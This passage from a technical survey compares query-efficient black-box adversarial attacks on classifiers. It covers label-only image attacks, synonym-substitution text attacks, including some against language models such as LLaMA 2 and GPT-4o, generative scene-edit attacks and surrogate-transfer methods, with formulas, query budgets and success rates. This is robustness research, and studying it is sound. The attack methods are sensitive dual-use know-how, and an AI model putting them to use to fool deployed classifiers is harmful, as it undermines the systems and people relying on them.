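λ^T (r₀ − r) + γ Σ λ^(T−i) rᵢ / √Nᵢ.

Here r₀ is the starting distance, rᵢ the distance in iteration i, Nᵢ the number of probes in that iteration, and γ a constant that depends on how the probes vary. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess distance that remains after an iteration with a perfect direction. The first term comes from the curvature and shrinks with more iterations. The second comes from inaccurate estimates, and an error made in iteration i is multiplied by λ in every later iteration.

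In the best division of a fixed total, one extra query would reduce the second term by the same amount in any iteration. If the distances rᵢ are roughly equal, an extra query in iteration i reduces it in proportion to λ^(−i) / Nᵢ^(3/2). Setting these amounts equal gives

Nᵢ₊₁ / Nᵢ ≈ λ^(−2/3).

Rahmati and colleagues start with a batch of 70 probes and set λ = 0.6, which makes each batch about 1.4 times as large as the last.

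| Iteration | HopSkipJump probes | GeoDA probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | 141 | 98 |
| 5 | 224 | 273 |
| 10 | 316 | 1,500 |
| 14 | 374 | about 5,900 |

Both attacks' batches grow at a similar rate at first, but HopSkipJump's growth slows while GeoDA's continues at the same rate. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump completes 42 iterations, while GeoDA completes only 14 and uses nearly 30% of its probes in the last one. For a budget of 1,000 queries and six iterations, GeoDA's formula gives batches of about 60, 85, 119, 168, 236 and 332.

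In a test of three ways to divide the queries among iterations, growing batches produced the smallest changes, equal batches did worse, and putting every query into one iteration did worst. The advantage of growing batches probably applies more generally than the exact ratio, because Rahmati and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on only ten images. The formula also minimises an upper limit on the error, which may not minimise the error itself, and it doesn't count the queries used to locate the boundary.

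### What an early stop costs

An attack that runs out of queries early still returns an image that fools the victim model, but the image is further from the original. Rahmati and colleagues measured the median L2 distance on ResNet-50 at three query budgets. For comparison, changing every colour value by 0.05 gives a distance of about 19.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
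|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

GeoDA's main advantage over HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries comes from searching only low-frequency patterns, as SimBA-DCT does when the model returns scores. An attacker with a surrogate model can also bias the probes towards the surrogate's gradient.

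If an attack succeeds only when its L2 distance is at most 5, all four attacks in the table would fail on more than half of the images after 1,000 queries. The Square attack, which uses the scores, needed a median of 170 queries under the same limit on ResNet-50. The tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attacks need at least several times as many queries without the scores.

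Attacks on small images need fewer queries. On 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, Chen and colleagues found that after 1,000 queries, about 70% of HopSkipJump's images were within 8/255 of the original in every colour value. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

Targeted attacks need many more queries, because they start from a photograph of something else and must remove nearly all of it. In Chen and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 71.99 after 1,000 queries, 38.79 after 5,000 and 10.95 after 20,000. The version for the ℓ∞ distance reached a median of 0.091 after 20,000 queries, still above the limit of 0.05 common in score-based tests. Even so, HopSkipJump used far fewer queries than the 2018 label-only attack, which needed a median of 2.7 million.

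A GeoDA variant that changes only a few colour values also succeeds early and then improves slowly. With 500 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 88.4% of images by changing a median of 4.3% of the values. With 10,000 queries, the success rate rose to 91.2% and the median fell to 2.4%.

### Searching a compressed version of the image

Random changes to pixels leave grain that a viewer may notice, especially if the search stops early. Khine, Li and colleagues avoid much of this grain by searching with an autoencoder (*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2026). An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks in which an encoder E compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder G turns such a list back into an image.

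The difficulty is that decoding loses fine detail. An attack that sent the decoded image straight to the victim would blur the photograph even before changing its meaning to the classifier. Latent Geometric Chords (LGC) adds only the difference between two decoded images to the original:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(E(x)).

The attack starts with z = E(x), so the two decoded images cancel and x′ equals x. As the attack changes z, only the resulting change in the decoded image is added to the photograph.

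The search over z resembles HopSkipJump and uses 30√t probes in iteration t to estimate a direction. It then looks for the boundary along a semicircle that joins the original's latent vector to the current boundary point. The latent distance to the original cannot increase, because no point on the semicircle is farther away than the current one. The semicircular path comes from CGBA, an earlier attack on pixels.

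The table gives average results on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. Each cell lists SSIM (higher is better), LPIPS (lower is better) and the L2 distance.

| Test | HopSkipJump | CGBA | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 0.546, 0.387, 29.0 | 0.682, 0.342, 23.0 | 0.977, 0.049, 7.3 |
| Untargeted, 10,000 queries | 0.936, 0.082, 4.7 | 0.892, 0.147, 9.5 | 0.997, 0.015, 2.4 |
| Targeted, 1,000 queries | 0.449, 0.547, 61.9 | 0.373, 0.624, 88.5 | 0.701, 0.358, 65.9 |
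| Targeted, 10,000 queries | 0.726, 0.290, 21.6 | 0.326, 0.651, 77.9 | 0.960, 0.075, 12.8 |

LGC's clearest gain is in untargeted attacks, where its images after 1,000 queries were closer to the originals than HopSkipJump's were after 5,000. For targeted attacks, the sixfold reduction in L2 distance that Khine and colleagues emphasise is relative to CGBA, which made little progress on that task. HopSkipJump's L2 distance on targeted attacks was smaller than LGC's after 1,000 queries, but about 1.7 times as large after 10,000.

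LGC is also not the best on every measure. In untargeted attacks on a Vision Transformer (ViT), CGBA had an L2 distance of 1.7 after 10,000 queries, compared with 3.1 for LGC, although LGC had slightly better SSIM and LPIPS scores. Khine and colleagues attribute LGC's better scores to the visible noise that pixel attacks add. They support this claim with automatic measures and sample pictures, but no viewer ratings.

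Against a ViT trained to resist adversarial examples, targeted LGC had an average SSIM of 0.941 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.394 for HopSkipJump. The same autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, also worked in attacks on place and face classifiers, so the attacker does not need a new one for each task.

Khine and colleagues argue that taking differences doubles the number of dimensions available to the search. Their proof gives only an upper limit, and it lets both decoded images vary. In an attack on one photograph, one of them, G(E(x)), is fixed, so the search has no more dimensions than the latent vector. Taking differences more likely helps by cancelling the decoder's errors. The targeted version may adjust its starting point by minimising a cross-entropy loss, which requires a classifier's probabilities. The paper does not specify which classifier supplies them. If it is the victim,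 the targeted results do not come from labels alone.

HopSkipJump's results vary greatly between papers, which makes small differences between newer attacks hard to interpret. After 1,000 queries in an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, Chen et al. measured a median L2 distance of 9.75, Rahmati et al. measured 14.56 and Khine et al. measured 23.87. This spread is much larger than the gap between HopSkipJump and the basic version of GeoDA.

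### The same search with words

Text attacks can follow the same pattern, except that no text lies halfway between two words. They cannot run a binary search along a line, so they restore original words instead. Most of them work in three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes.
2. Put original words back wherever the label stays wrong without the substitute.
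3. Replace the remaining substitutes with better ones, keeping only texts that still fool the victim.

The four attacks below have much the same first two stages but differ in how they carry out the third. The genetic search that Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi published in 2021 keeps a population of altered texts, recombines and changes them, and favours those closest in meaning to the original. Maintaining the population takes many queries. TextHoaxer (2022) represents each substitution as a shift between word embeddings and uses yes-or-no answers to estimate a helpful shift at each position, much as HopSkipJump does for pixels. HQA-Attack (2024) ranks the positions and uses a trial synonym at each one to predict which kind of substitute will work, so it does not have to query every synonym.

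*LBA* criticises these methods for settling one position after another, because a poor early choice can rule out a better combination. The LBA attack instead returns to the same positions repeatedly. In each round it puts a random synonym at one of the positions that the starting text had changed, then decides whether the result is worth a query. The probability of accepting a candidate x′ in place of the current text c depends on

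α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(c | x′)] / [π(c) × g(x′ | c)]).

The term g is a correction based on similarity of meaning, and π is the product of two scores. One is a quality score that gives a weight of 0.50 to restoring original words, 0.25 to similarity of meaning, 0.15 to grammar and 0.10 to perplexity. The other measures how often changes at the chosen position j have altered the label so far:

A(j) = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(k)),

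where f(j) is the number of label changes credited to position j, and the sum covers all positions. A position with two more successes than another has a score about 7.4 times as high, so the search quickly concentrates on a few words. Rejected candidates use no queries. When an accepted candidate fools the victim, LBA again tries to restore original words.

This scheme adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method with guarantees about what happens after many rounds. Those guarantees are of little use in a search of 50 queries, so the evidence for LBA comes from its experiments. In one experiment, the attack altered 14.0% of words when it used both scores, 16.6% when it used only the quality score, and 19.6% when it used only the history of label changes.

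### Similarity and words changed at each budget

The *LBA* paper set three query budgets for each type of text, and these include the queries used to find the starting text. The budgets were 50, 100 and 150 queries for film review sentences, which average 20 words, and 200, 400 and 600 for Yelp reviews, which average 152 words. The table shows results against BERT at the lowest and highest budgets. Each cell gives the share of words changed and the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings.

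| Attack | Sentences, 50 queries | Sentences, 150 queries | Yelp, 200 queries | Yelp, 600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 31.0%, 0.72 | 24.1%, 0.78 | 34.2%, 0.69 | 20.2%, 0.80 |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6%, 0.79 | 15.8%, 0.85 | 17.2%, 0.86 | 11.3%, 0.91 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2%, 0.76 | 14.4%, 0.87 | 23.7%, 0.79 | 12.9%, 0.90 |
| LBA | 14.0%, 0.85 | 12.1%, 0.87 | 8.2%, 0.93 | 6.6%, 0.94 |

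All four attacks used the same method to find the starting text, so they had the same success rate at a given budget. For the sentences, the rate was 90.7% with 50 queries and 94.6% with 150. The rest of the search affected only the quality of the texts.

Stopping early therefore hurts HQA-Attack much more than LBA. HQA-Attack changed about one word in four with 50 queries and about one in seven with 150, while LBA made most of its improvement in the first 50. By 150 queries, the two attacks produced texts almost equally similar to the originals on these short texts, although LBA still changed fewer words. LBA's lead lasted longer on the Yelp reviews, which offer many more combinations of words to change.

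TextFooler, which uses the victim's scores, succeeded on only 13.7% of the sentences with 50 queries. It changed 11.4% of the words in those sentences, fewer than any label-only attack, but this average covers only the sentences that were easy enough to attack within the budget. When a forward search stops early, the BODEGA score usually gives it no credit, because its text is close to the original but does not fool the victim. A reverse search that stops early gets partial credit because its text does fool the victim, though it may no longer read like the original.

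In the paper's samples, made with intermediate budgets, LBA changed the label of a sentence praising an espionage film by replacing only "best" with "preferable". TextHoaxer changed seven words and produced phrases such as "eloped the cuffed of its singly". But a small number of changes does not guarantee a natural text, since LBA also turned a restaurant's "top notch" service into "top buttocks".

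Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered texts from each attack. For the short sentences, made with 100 queries each, they chose the original label for 70.4% of LBA's texts, 66.0% of TextHoaxer's, 65.2% of HQA-Attack's and 62.8% of the genetic search's. Guessing would give 50%. For longer IMDB reviews, made with 700 queries, the figure for LBA was 90.6%.

GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, agreed with the original label for 66.2% of LBA's sentences and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's at 50 queries, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered sentences. If an attack counts as successful only when GPT-4o still agrees with the original label, LBA's success rate on the sentences falls from 90.7% to about 60%.

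### Language models as victims

The same paper tested the attacks on three language models used as classifiers, with the smallest budgets. The success rates again apply to all the label-only attacks tested.

| Victim | Sentences: success rate | Sentences: words changed by LBA | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
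| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

On Yelp reviews, all three language models resisted the attacks better than BERT. LBA changed fewer words than its rivals in every test. On the sentences classified by GPT-4o, TextHoaxer changed 32.6% of words and HQA-Attack 31.8%. But LBA's texts for GPT-4o were less similar to the originals, averaging 0.79 for sentences and 0.77 for Yelp reviews, well below its results on BERT. The volunteers did not rate these texts, so some successful attacks may have changed the review's actual sentiment.

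It is also unclear which model the strongest victim was. The paper calls it GPT-4o but gives its version as GPT-4o-mini-tts, which is a text-to-speech model. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so the results provide little evidence about how well label-only attacks work on 2026 language models.

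## Searching over realistic image edits instead of pixels

The image attacks described so far mostly keep the altered picture close to the original by limiting pixel changes. An attacker can instead make large changes, as long as the result is a realistic picture of the same thing. A photograph of a van in fog differs from one of the same van in sunshine in nearly every pixel, but people call both of them a van. Researchers call such altered pictures unrestricted adversarial examples. Fazlija and colleagues define them partly by the condition

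arg max P_H(y | x′) = arg max P_H(y | x),

where P_H(y | x) is the probability that a human annotator gives image x the label y. The label that people choose most often must therefore be the same before and after the edit. The definition also requires that the victim model get the edited image wrong and that the edit be imperceptible.

### Fewer numbers to search

Searching only realistic images leaves far fewer candidates, because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can be used to search them. Its generator turns a short latent vector into an image, and a second network classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images realistic.

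In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN on photographs of churches and towers. The GAN turns a latent vector of 128 numbers into a 64 × 64 colour picture, which has 12,288 colour values. If an attacker estimates a gradient from 25 random directions, the estimate's expected cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.05 when searching over pixels and 0.44 when searching over the latent vector.

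Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether such an edit is valid. As Zhao and colleagues point out, slightly rotating or shifting a picture can change many pixels without changing what it shows. Redrawing one stroke changes few pixels but can turn one digit into another. Resistance to small pixel changes also seems to offer little protection against latent changes. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) found no positive association between the two kinds of robustness.

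### From random sampling to limited queries

Zhao and colleagues also train an inverter I, which finds a latent vector for a given image. With G as the generator, they look for the closest latent vector whose image changes the victim's label:

z* = arg min ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search draws 5,000 random latent vectors within a distance of 0.01 from I(x), turns each into an image and queries the victim. If no label changes, it draws another 5,000 at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. This needs only labels, but because the sampling is blind, it takes many queries even though the latent vector is short. Against LeNet, a classifier of handwritten digits, the average adversarial example lay at a distance of 1.61, which takes about 800,000 queries to reach. A version that starts with a wide search and then narrows it was about four times faster, but would still need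 about 200,000 queries if the number of queries fell in proportion to the running time.

*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) replaced the blind sampling with HopSkipJump, the label-only search along the decision boundary. Its attack, Latent-HSJA, tries to make a face recogniser mistake one person for another. It encodes a photograph of each person as a latent vector of StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. The search starts at the target person's vector and moves towards the original person's, so every query is an image of a complete face.

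Searching over realistic edits helps most when queries are scarce. Against a model that recognises 307 people, Latent-HSJA had an average LPIPS of 0.119 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.287 for HopSkipJump on pixels (lower is better). After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump did better, with 0.029 compared with 0.049 for Latent-HSJA. The comparison favours Latent-HSJA, because Na and colleagues measured its distance from the GAN's reconstruction of the original photograph. That measurement excludes reconstruction error, which Khine and colleagues list among the method's main weaknesses. They also object that the method needs a generator trained on the right kind of image, such as faces.

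Researchers still search GANs directly. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies an evolutionary search to the latent vectors of small digit and object images. Many newer attacks use diffusion models, often without querying the victim model during the search. For example, *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the edit on a surrogate model and relies on the edit transferring to the victim.

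### Proposing edits in words

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written editing instructions. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) uses two ready-made models. Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that accepts images, writes the instructions, and FLUX.2 [klein], an image editor, carries them out. The attacker needs the victim's confidence scores and may send at most 100 queries per image. Each round works as follows:

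1. Gemma receives the photograph, its correct label and the results of earlier rounds. It writes three instructions, one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the material or colour of the object.
2. The editor applies each instruction to the original photograph, and the attacker queries the victim with the three results.
3. The attacker ranks the instructions by the victim's margin, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. A positive margin means that the edit has fooled the victim.
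4. Starting with the best instruction, the attacker adds the others one at a time, in order of rank, and queries the victim with each combined edit. An addition stays only if it raises the margin.
5. Gemma learns which instruction did best and which did worse. In the next round it writes more specific versions of the best one and avoids what the others had in common.

The search ends when an edit fools the victim model and passes a realism check, or when the queries run out. From the second round on, the best combination so far is compared with the new instructions. A combination can hold only one instruction of each type, so a newer background replaces an older one.

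An invented first round for a photograph of a van, with a starting margin of −0.80, shows how combining helps:

| Query | Edit | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Van in a snowy field | −0.35 | Second best |
| 2 | Van in thick fog | −0.20 | Best single edit |
| 3 | Van in dull brown paint | −0.60 | Third best |
| 4 | Fog and snowy field | −0.05 | Keep the field |
| 5 | Fog, snowy field and brown paint | +0.10 | Fools the victim |

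No single edit succeeds, but all three together do. A full first round takes five queries, and later rounds take six to eight because they also test parts of the earlier combination. A budget of 100 queries therefore allows about 12 to 16 full rounds.

Gemma also runs the realism check. It compares the original and edited pictures side by side to determine whether the edit follows the instruction, whether the main object is still the same, and whether anything else has changed. If it rejects the edited picture, it outputs a short reason, which it can use when writing the next instructions.

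### Results with 100 queries

Song and colleagues tested ASA on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and eight victim models. They compared it with four other attacks that combine queries with generative or learned models. The strongest of these four was usually MCG, the surrogate-assisted attack that *BlackboxBench* ranked first. The mean query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Victim | ASA success | ASA mean queries | Best rival's success |
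|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% (MCG) |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% (MCG) |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% (DIFAttack) |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% (MCG) |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% (MCG) |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% (MCG) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% (MCG) |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% (MCG) |

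The two adversarially trained victim models were the easiest to fool. They were trained on small pixel changes, which do not resemble a new background or a coat of snow.

However, most of the rival attacks must keep their pixel changes small, while ASA can replace the whole background. ASA's images for Swin scored 0.78 for similarity to their originals, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the four rivals, on a measure based on the image-recognition network DINOv2. The comparison also leaves out the Square attack, which needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. ASA's lead on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that scene edits need fewer queries than pixel changes.

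ASA also took less computing time, at 26 seconds per image compared with about 1,050 for MCG. MCG needed another 19 hours of training beforehand. ASA's figure excludes the time other organisations had already spent training Gemma and the image editor.

Song and colleagues then reused the successful instructions on new photographs of the same classes. Instructions found by attacking Swin led to errors on 43% of the new photographs, averaged over 11 victims. Instructions written without feedback or combination led to errors on 31%. The 43% appears to include photographs that the victims would have misclassified without any edit, and Song and colleagues mention no realism check for this test. The gap between 43% and 31% is better evidence that the search finds reusable weaknesses, although it may partly reflect how many classes each method found an instruction for.

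### Searching inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* queries the victim between these steps. It first compresses the photograph into the latent form used by Stable Diffusion 2.0 and adds some noise by running the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards. It then alternates between searching for a small change to the latent values that raises the victim's score for the leading wrong class and running one denoising step, which pulls the result back towards a realistic version of the original.

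The attack runs six searches, one before the first denoising step and one after each of the five steps. With up to 60 queries per search, an image takes at most 360 queries, and with 120 it takes at most 720. The searches can use any of six score-based methods. The table shows the average accuracy of the 11 victim models, which was 89.4% before the attack.

| Search method | Accuracy, 360 queries | Accuracy, 720 queries |
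|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Like NES, ZOsignSGD estimates the gradient from random probes. Both did better than the Square attack, which had been far stronger than NES on pixels. The paper attributes the difference to how much of the latent each query changes. NES and ZOsignSGD change every value, the Square attack changes one patch, and SimBA changes a single value. The Square attack may also lose its advantage because its squares no longer match the classifier's filters once the decoder turns them into an image.

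The attack can also use the diffusion model's knowledge of the wrong class. At each denoising step the model predicts the noise to remove, and a text prompt c shifts this prediction. The guided prediction is

ε̃ = ε(∅) + w [ε(c_original) − ε(∅)] + s [ε(c_wrong) − ε(∅)],

where ε(∅) is the prediction without a class prompt and c_wrong names the victim's current second choice. The weight w is 2.5. With s also at 2.5, the picture moves towards the wrong class with the same weight as towards the correct one. This lowered the accuracy under ZOsignSGD from 12.1% to 6.1% at the larger budget, with only five more queries per image. It also raised the average LPIPS from 0.107 to 0.164, a larger visible change.

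A gentler version uses queries to find a small shift in the original prompt instead. It reduced average accuracy to 15.4% with up to 665 queries, a weaker attack than using 720 queries on the latent values alone. The SignHunter, Square and SimBA versions did benefit from dividing their queries between the prompt and the latent values, though the gains ranged from slight to substantial.

The paper also adapted Latent-HSJA to the same diffusion model. This attack's images end up almost exactly on the decision boundary, and many return to the correct class when the attacker saves them as ordinary 8-bit files. A longer search made the images look more like the originals but made the saved files less effective, with ResNet-50's accuracy rising from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200.

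Both 2026 attacks used a 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible test set and share six types of victim model, so they can be roughly compared. The table shows the share of images that fooled each victim model. The diffusion attack uses ZOsignSGD without class guidance, and its figures include images that the model misclassified before the attack.

| Victim | ASA, up to 100 queries | Diffusion attack, up to 360 | Diffusion attack, up to 720 |
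|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 66.8% | 77.6% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 84.1% | 89.9% |

ASA fooled all six victim models more often, with less than a third of the queries. The diffusion attack changes less of the scene. It keeps the object's pose and the background, and mainly alters fine textures such as terrain or a licence plate. The papers measure similarity to the original image differently, so they do not show how many more queries this closer match requires.

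### Whether the edited picture still shows the same thing

The main objection to large edits is that they may change the correct answer. If the editor turns a church into a tower and the victim model classifies it as "tower", that classification is correct. Zhao and colleagues' examples come close to this. To change "church" to "tower", their search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. They acknowledge that they assumed small latent changes keep the class, and that some large changes did not keep it. Na and colleagues report that some of their images were unusable even though the latent distance was small.

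More accurate classifiers may make the problem worse, because fooling them takes larger edits. In a pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, participants said that 88% of the digits made to fool a weaker classifier looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made to fool LeNet. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants which digit they saw.

Other researchers have directly asked people to label the images. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, a 2018 paper on GAN-made images, counts an attack as successful only if human labels disagree with the classifier's. The workers who labeled the images could also reject one as showing none of the classes. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) and *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) also used human labels. The table compares these three papers' results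 with the checks used for the attacks in this section.

| Paper | Label check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | People judged naturalness and closeness to the original | No human labels |
| *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* | Three workers for each of 4,800 images | Majority chose the correct label for 99.2% |
| Na and colleagues | Automatic similarity measures | No human labels |
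| *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* | 60 people, 50 edited photographs | Most common choice was correct for 94% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma checked that the main object was unchanged | No human labels |
| *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* | Automatic similarity and quality measures | No human labels |

The human results show that large edits can preserve the label, but they don't show that ASA's edits or the diffusion attack's do, because the pictures came from other generators and from datasets with only 10 or 12 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds or objects, so a new colour or material is more likely to change the correct label. The diffusion attack with strong class guidance most needs a human check, because it is designed to add features of the wrong class that the victim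 is meant to predict.

In ASA, Gemma judges the results of its own instructions, and a long search gives it many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in ten edits that change the label. If it judges ten such edits and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 65%.

An edit can also make a second answer correct without changing the main object. ImageNet has classes for scenery, such as "alp" and "seashore", so if the editor puts mountains behind a van, "alp" is a reasonable answer. Song and colleagues count such an answer as a failed attack if the instruction named that class, which happened in 0.9% to 6.5% of cases. This rule misses classes that the editor adds without being told to, and classes that the instruction describes in other words.

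Assuming that every rival image keeps its correct label, ASA would tie with MCG on ResNet-50 if 12% of ASA's successful edits had changed the correct label. On the other seven victim models, between 43% and 73% of its successful edits would have to be invalid to erase its lead. ASA's lead on most of these models could therefore survive many labelling errors, but its reported success rates could still be far too high.

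## Saving queries with surrogates, past attacks and a planned budget

An attacker can learn about a victim model without querying it, by preparing on other models or by reusing answers from earlier attacks. An attacker with many inputs to alter, or several attacks to choose from, can also plan how to divide the queries among them.

### Transfer from a surrogate model

The attacker owns the surrogate model, so computing its gradient uses no queries to the victim. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error, cuts off any change beyond the perturbation budget, and repeats. The attacker then sends the image to the victim, and the attack succeeds with one query if the victim makes the same mistake as the surrogate.

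Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, measured how often images made to fool surrogates also fool the victim, in targeted attacks aimed at the least likely class. They attacked several surrogates together by adding up their losses. About 63% of the images fooled the victim on two easy datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On ImageNet only 3.4% did, and 0.2% did with the best single surrogate.

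Transfer also depends on whether the surrogates and the victim had similar training. The table shows transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for targeted attacks on an undefended victim and untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained one.

| Surrogates | Undefended victim | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Three undefended models | 65.6% | 9.4% |
| Two adversarially trained models | 18.1% | 37.8% |
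| All five | 63.5% | 9.5% |

Combining all five surrogates did not give the attacker the advantages of both sets. Suya and colleagues suspect that PGD mainly lowers the loss on the undefended surrogates, because they are easier to fool. An attacker who doesn't know how the provider trained the victim can test both sets. At the success rates for the adversarially trained victim, 20 images made with each set would give about eight successes for one set and two for the other.

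### Continuing from a failed candidate

Models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so an image that fools only the surrogate may still be close to fooling the victim. The hybrid attack in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* therefore first sends the victim the image crafted on the surrogate. If that image fails, a score-based search starts from it instead of the original, but the perturbation budget still limits the distance from the original.

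The table compares the two starting points for NES and for AutoZOOM, which estimates the gradient using an autoencoder. The averages include queries made in failed attacks.

| Victim | Search | Queries per success, from the original | Queries per success, hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 2,632 | 2,532 |
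| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

Surrogates also save queries on images that don't transfer immediately, by giving the search a better starting point. On the MNIST images that needed a search, this reduced the average from 3,248 queries to 770. Almost no ImageNet images transferred immediately, so nearly all of the 23% saving there came from better starting points. (The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, but its averages exceed this, so the actual limit must have been higher.) Against the adversarially trained victim, undefended surrogates saved 4% of queries, while adversarially trained ones saved about 20%.

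An attacker can also train the surrogates on the victim's answers during a search. Suya and colleagues added the images from each search step to the training data, with the labels the victim returned, and retrained the surrogates after every 50 or 100 attacked images. On MNIST this reduced the average number of queries from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average from 276 to 459, and the transfer rate fell from 65.6% to 19.7%. They suggest that the new training images, which were near-copies of a few originals, may have been too similar to improve the surrogates much. An attacker would notice such a fall in the transfer rate and could go back to the original surrogates.

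### The surrogate's gradient as a hint

Suya and colleagues also considered using the surrogates' gradients to guide the search on the victim. They did not pursue it because the surrogates' gradients were almost at right angles to the victim's. But random directions are too, which is why HopSkipJump needs about 100 queries to reach a cosine similarity of only 0.02 on a 224 × 224 image. A surrogate gradient with the same similarity would therefore save about 100 queries.

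Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, use surrogate gradients to improve the Boundary Attack, the label-only random walk. At each step, the Boundary Attack draws a random sideways direction η. Their version also computes the surrogate's gradient, at a point slightly closer to the original image, and keeps only its sideways part g. It then mixes the two:

direction = (1 − w) × η + w × g

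Both η and g have length 1. The attack ignores the surrogate when w = 0 and follows only the surrogate when w = 1, in which case it fails if the surrogate is wrong. Values of w up to 0.5 generally worked well, because the random part still lets the search explore other directions. A poor surrogate then slows the attack, whereas it would make a pure transfer attack fail.

The paper adds two more biases, neither of which needs a surrogate. One replaces independent random values with smooth noise patterns. The other uses a mask to concentrate changes where the current image differs most from the original, since changes elsewhere would have to be undone later.

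The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on Inception v3. An attack counted as successful if the L2 distance was below 25.89, the distance that results from changing every colour value by 0.05.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD transfer | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 1% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| With surrogate gradient | 2% | 6% | 19% | 38% |
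| With smooth noise and mask | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| With all three | 4% | 10% | 48% | 85% |

Most of the improvement came from the smooth noise and the mask. The surrogate gradient added little, and at 10,000 queries the version without it did slightly better (72% against 69%). Pure transfer was the best method at 500 queries but barely improved after that, so an attacker with these models should try transfer first and then search.

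A better surrogate may help more. In a 2018 contest that allowed 1,000 queries per image, Brunner and colleagues used two surrogates, one of them adversarially trained. Adding the surrogates' gradients to the smooth noise reduced the median L2 distance from 15.1 to 9.5. The contest images were smaller and the victim models were different, so the surrogates may not account for all of the difference between the two tests.

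Choosing a broader goal before the first query can also save queries. Brunner and colleagues tried to make Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of a person as a bear. They accepted any top label that contained the word "bear", including "grizzly bear", as long as no label referred to a person. The attack met this condition after 346 queries, although the changes were still visible.

### Learning which word changes work

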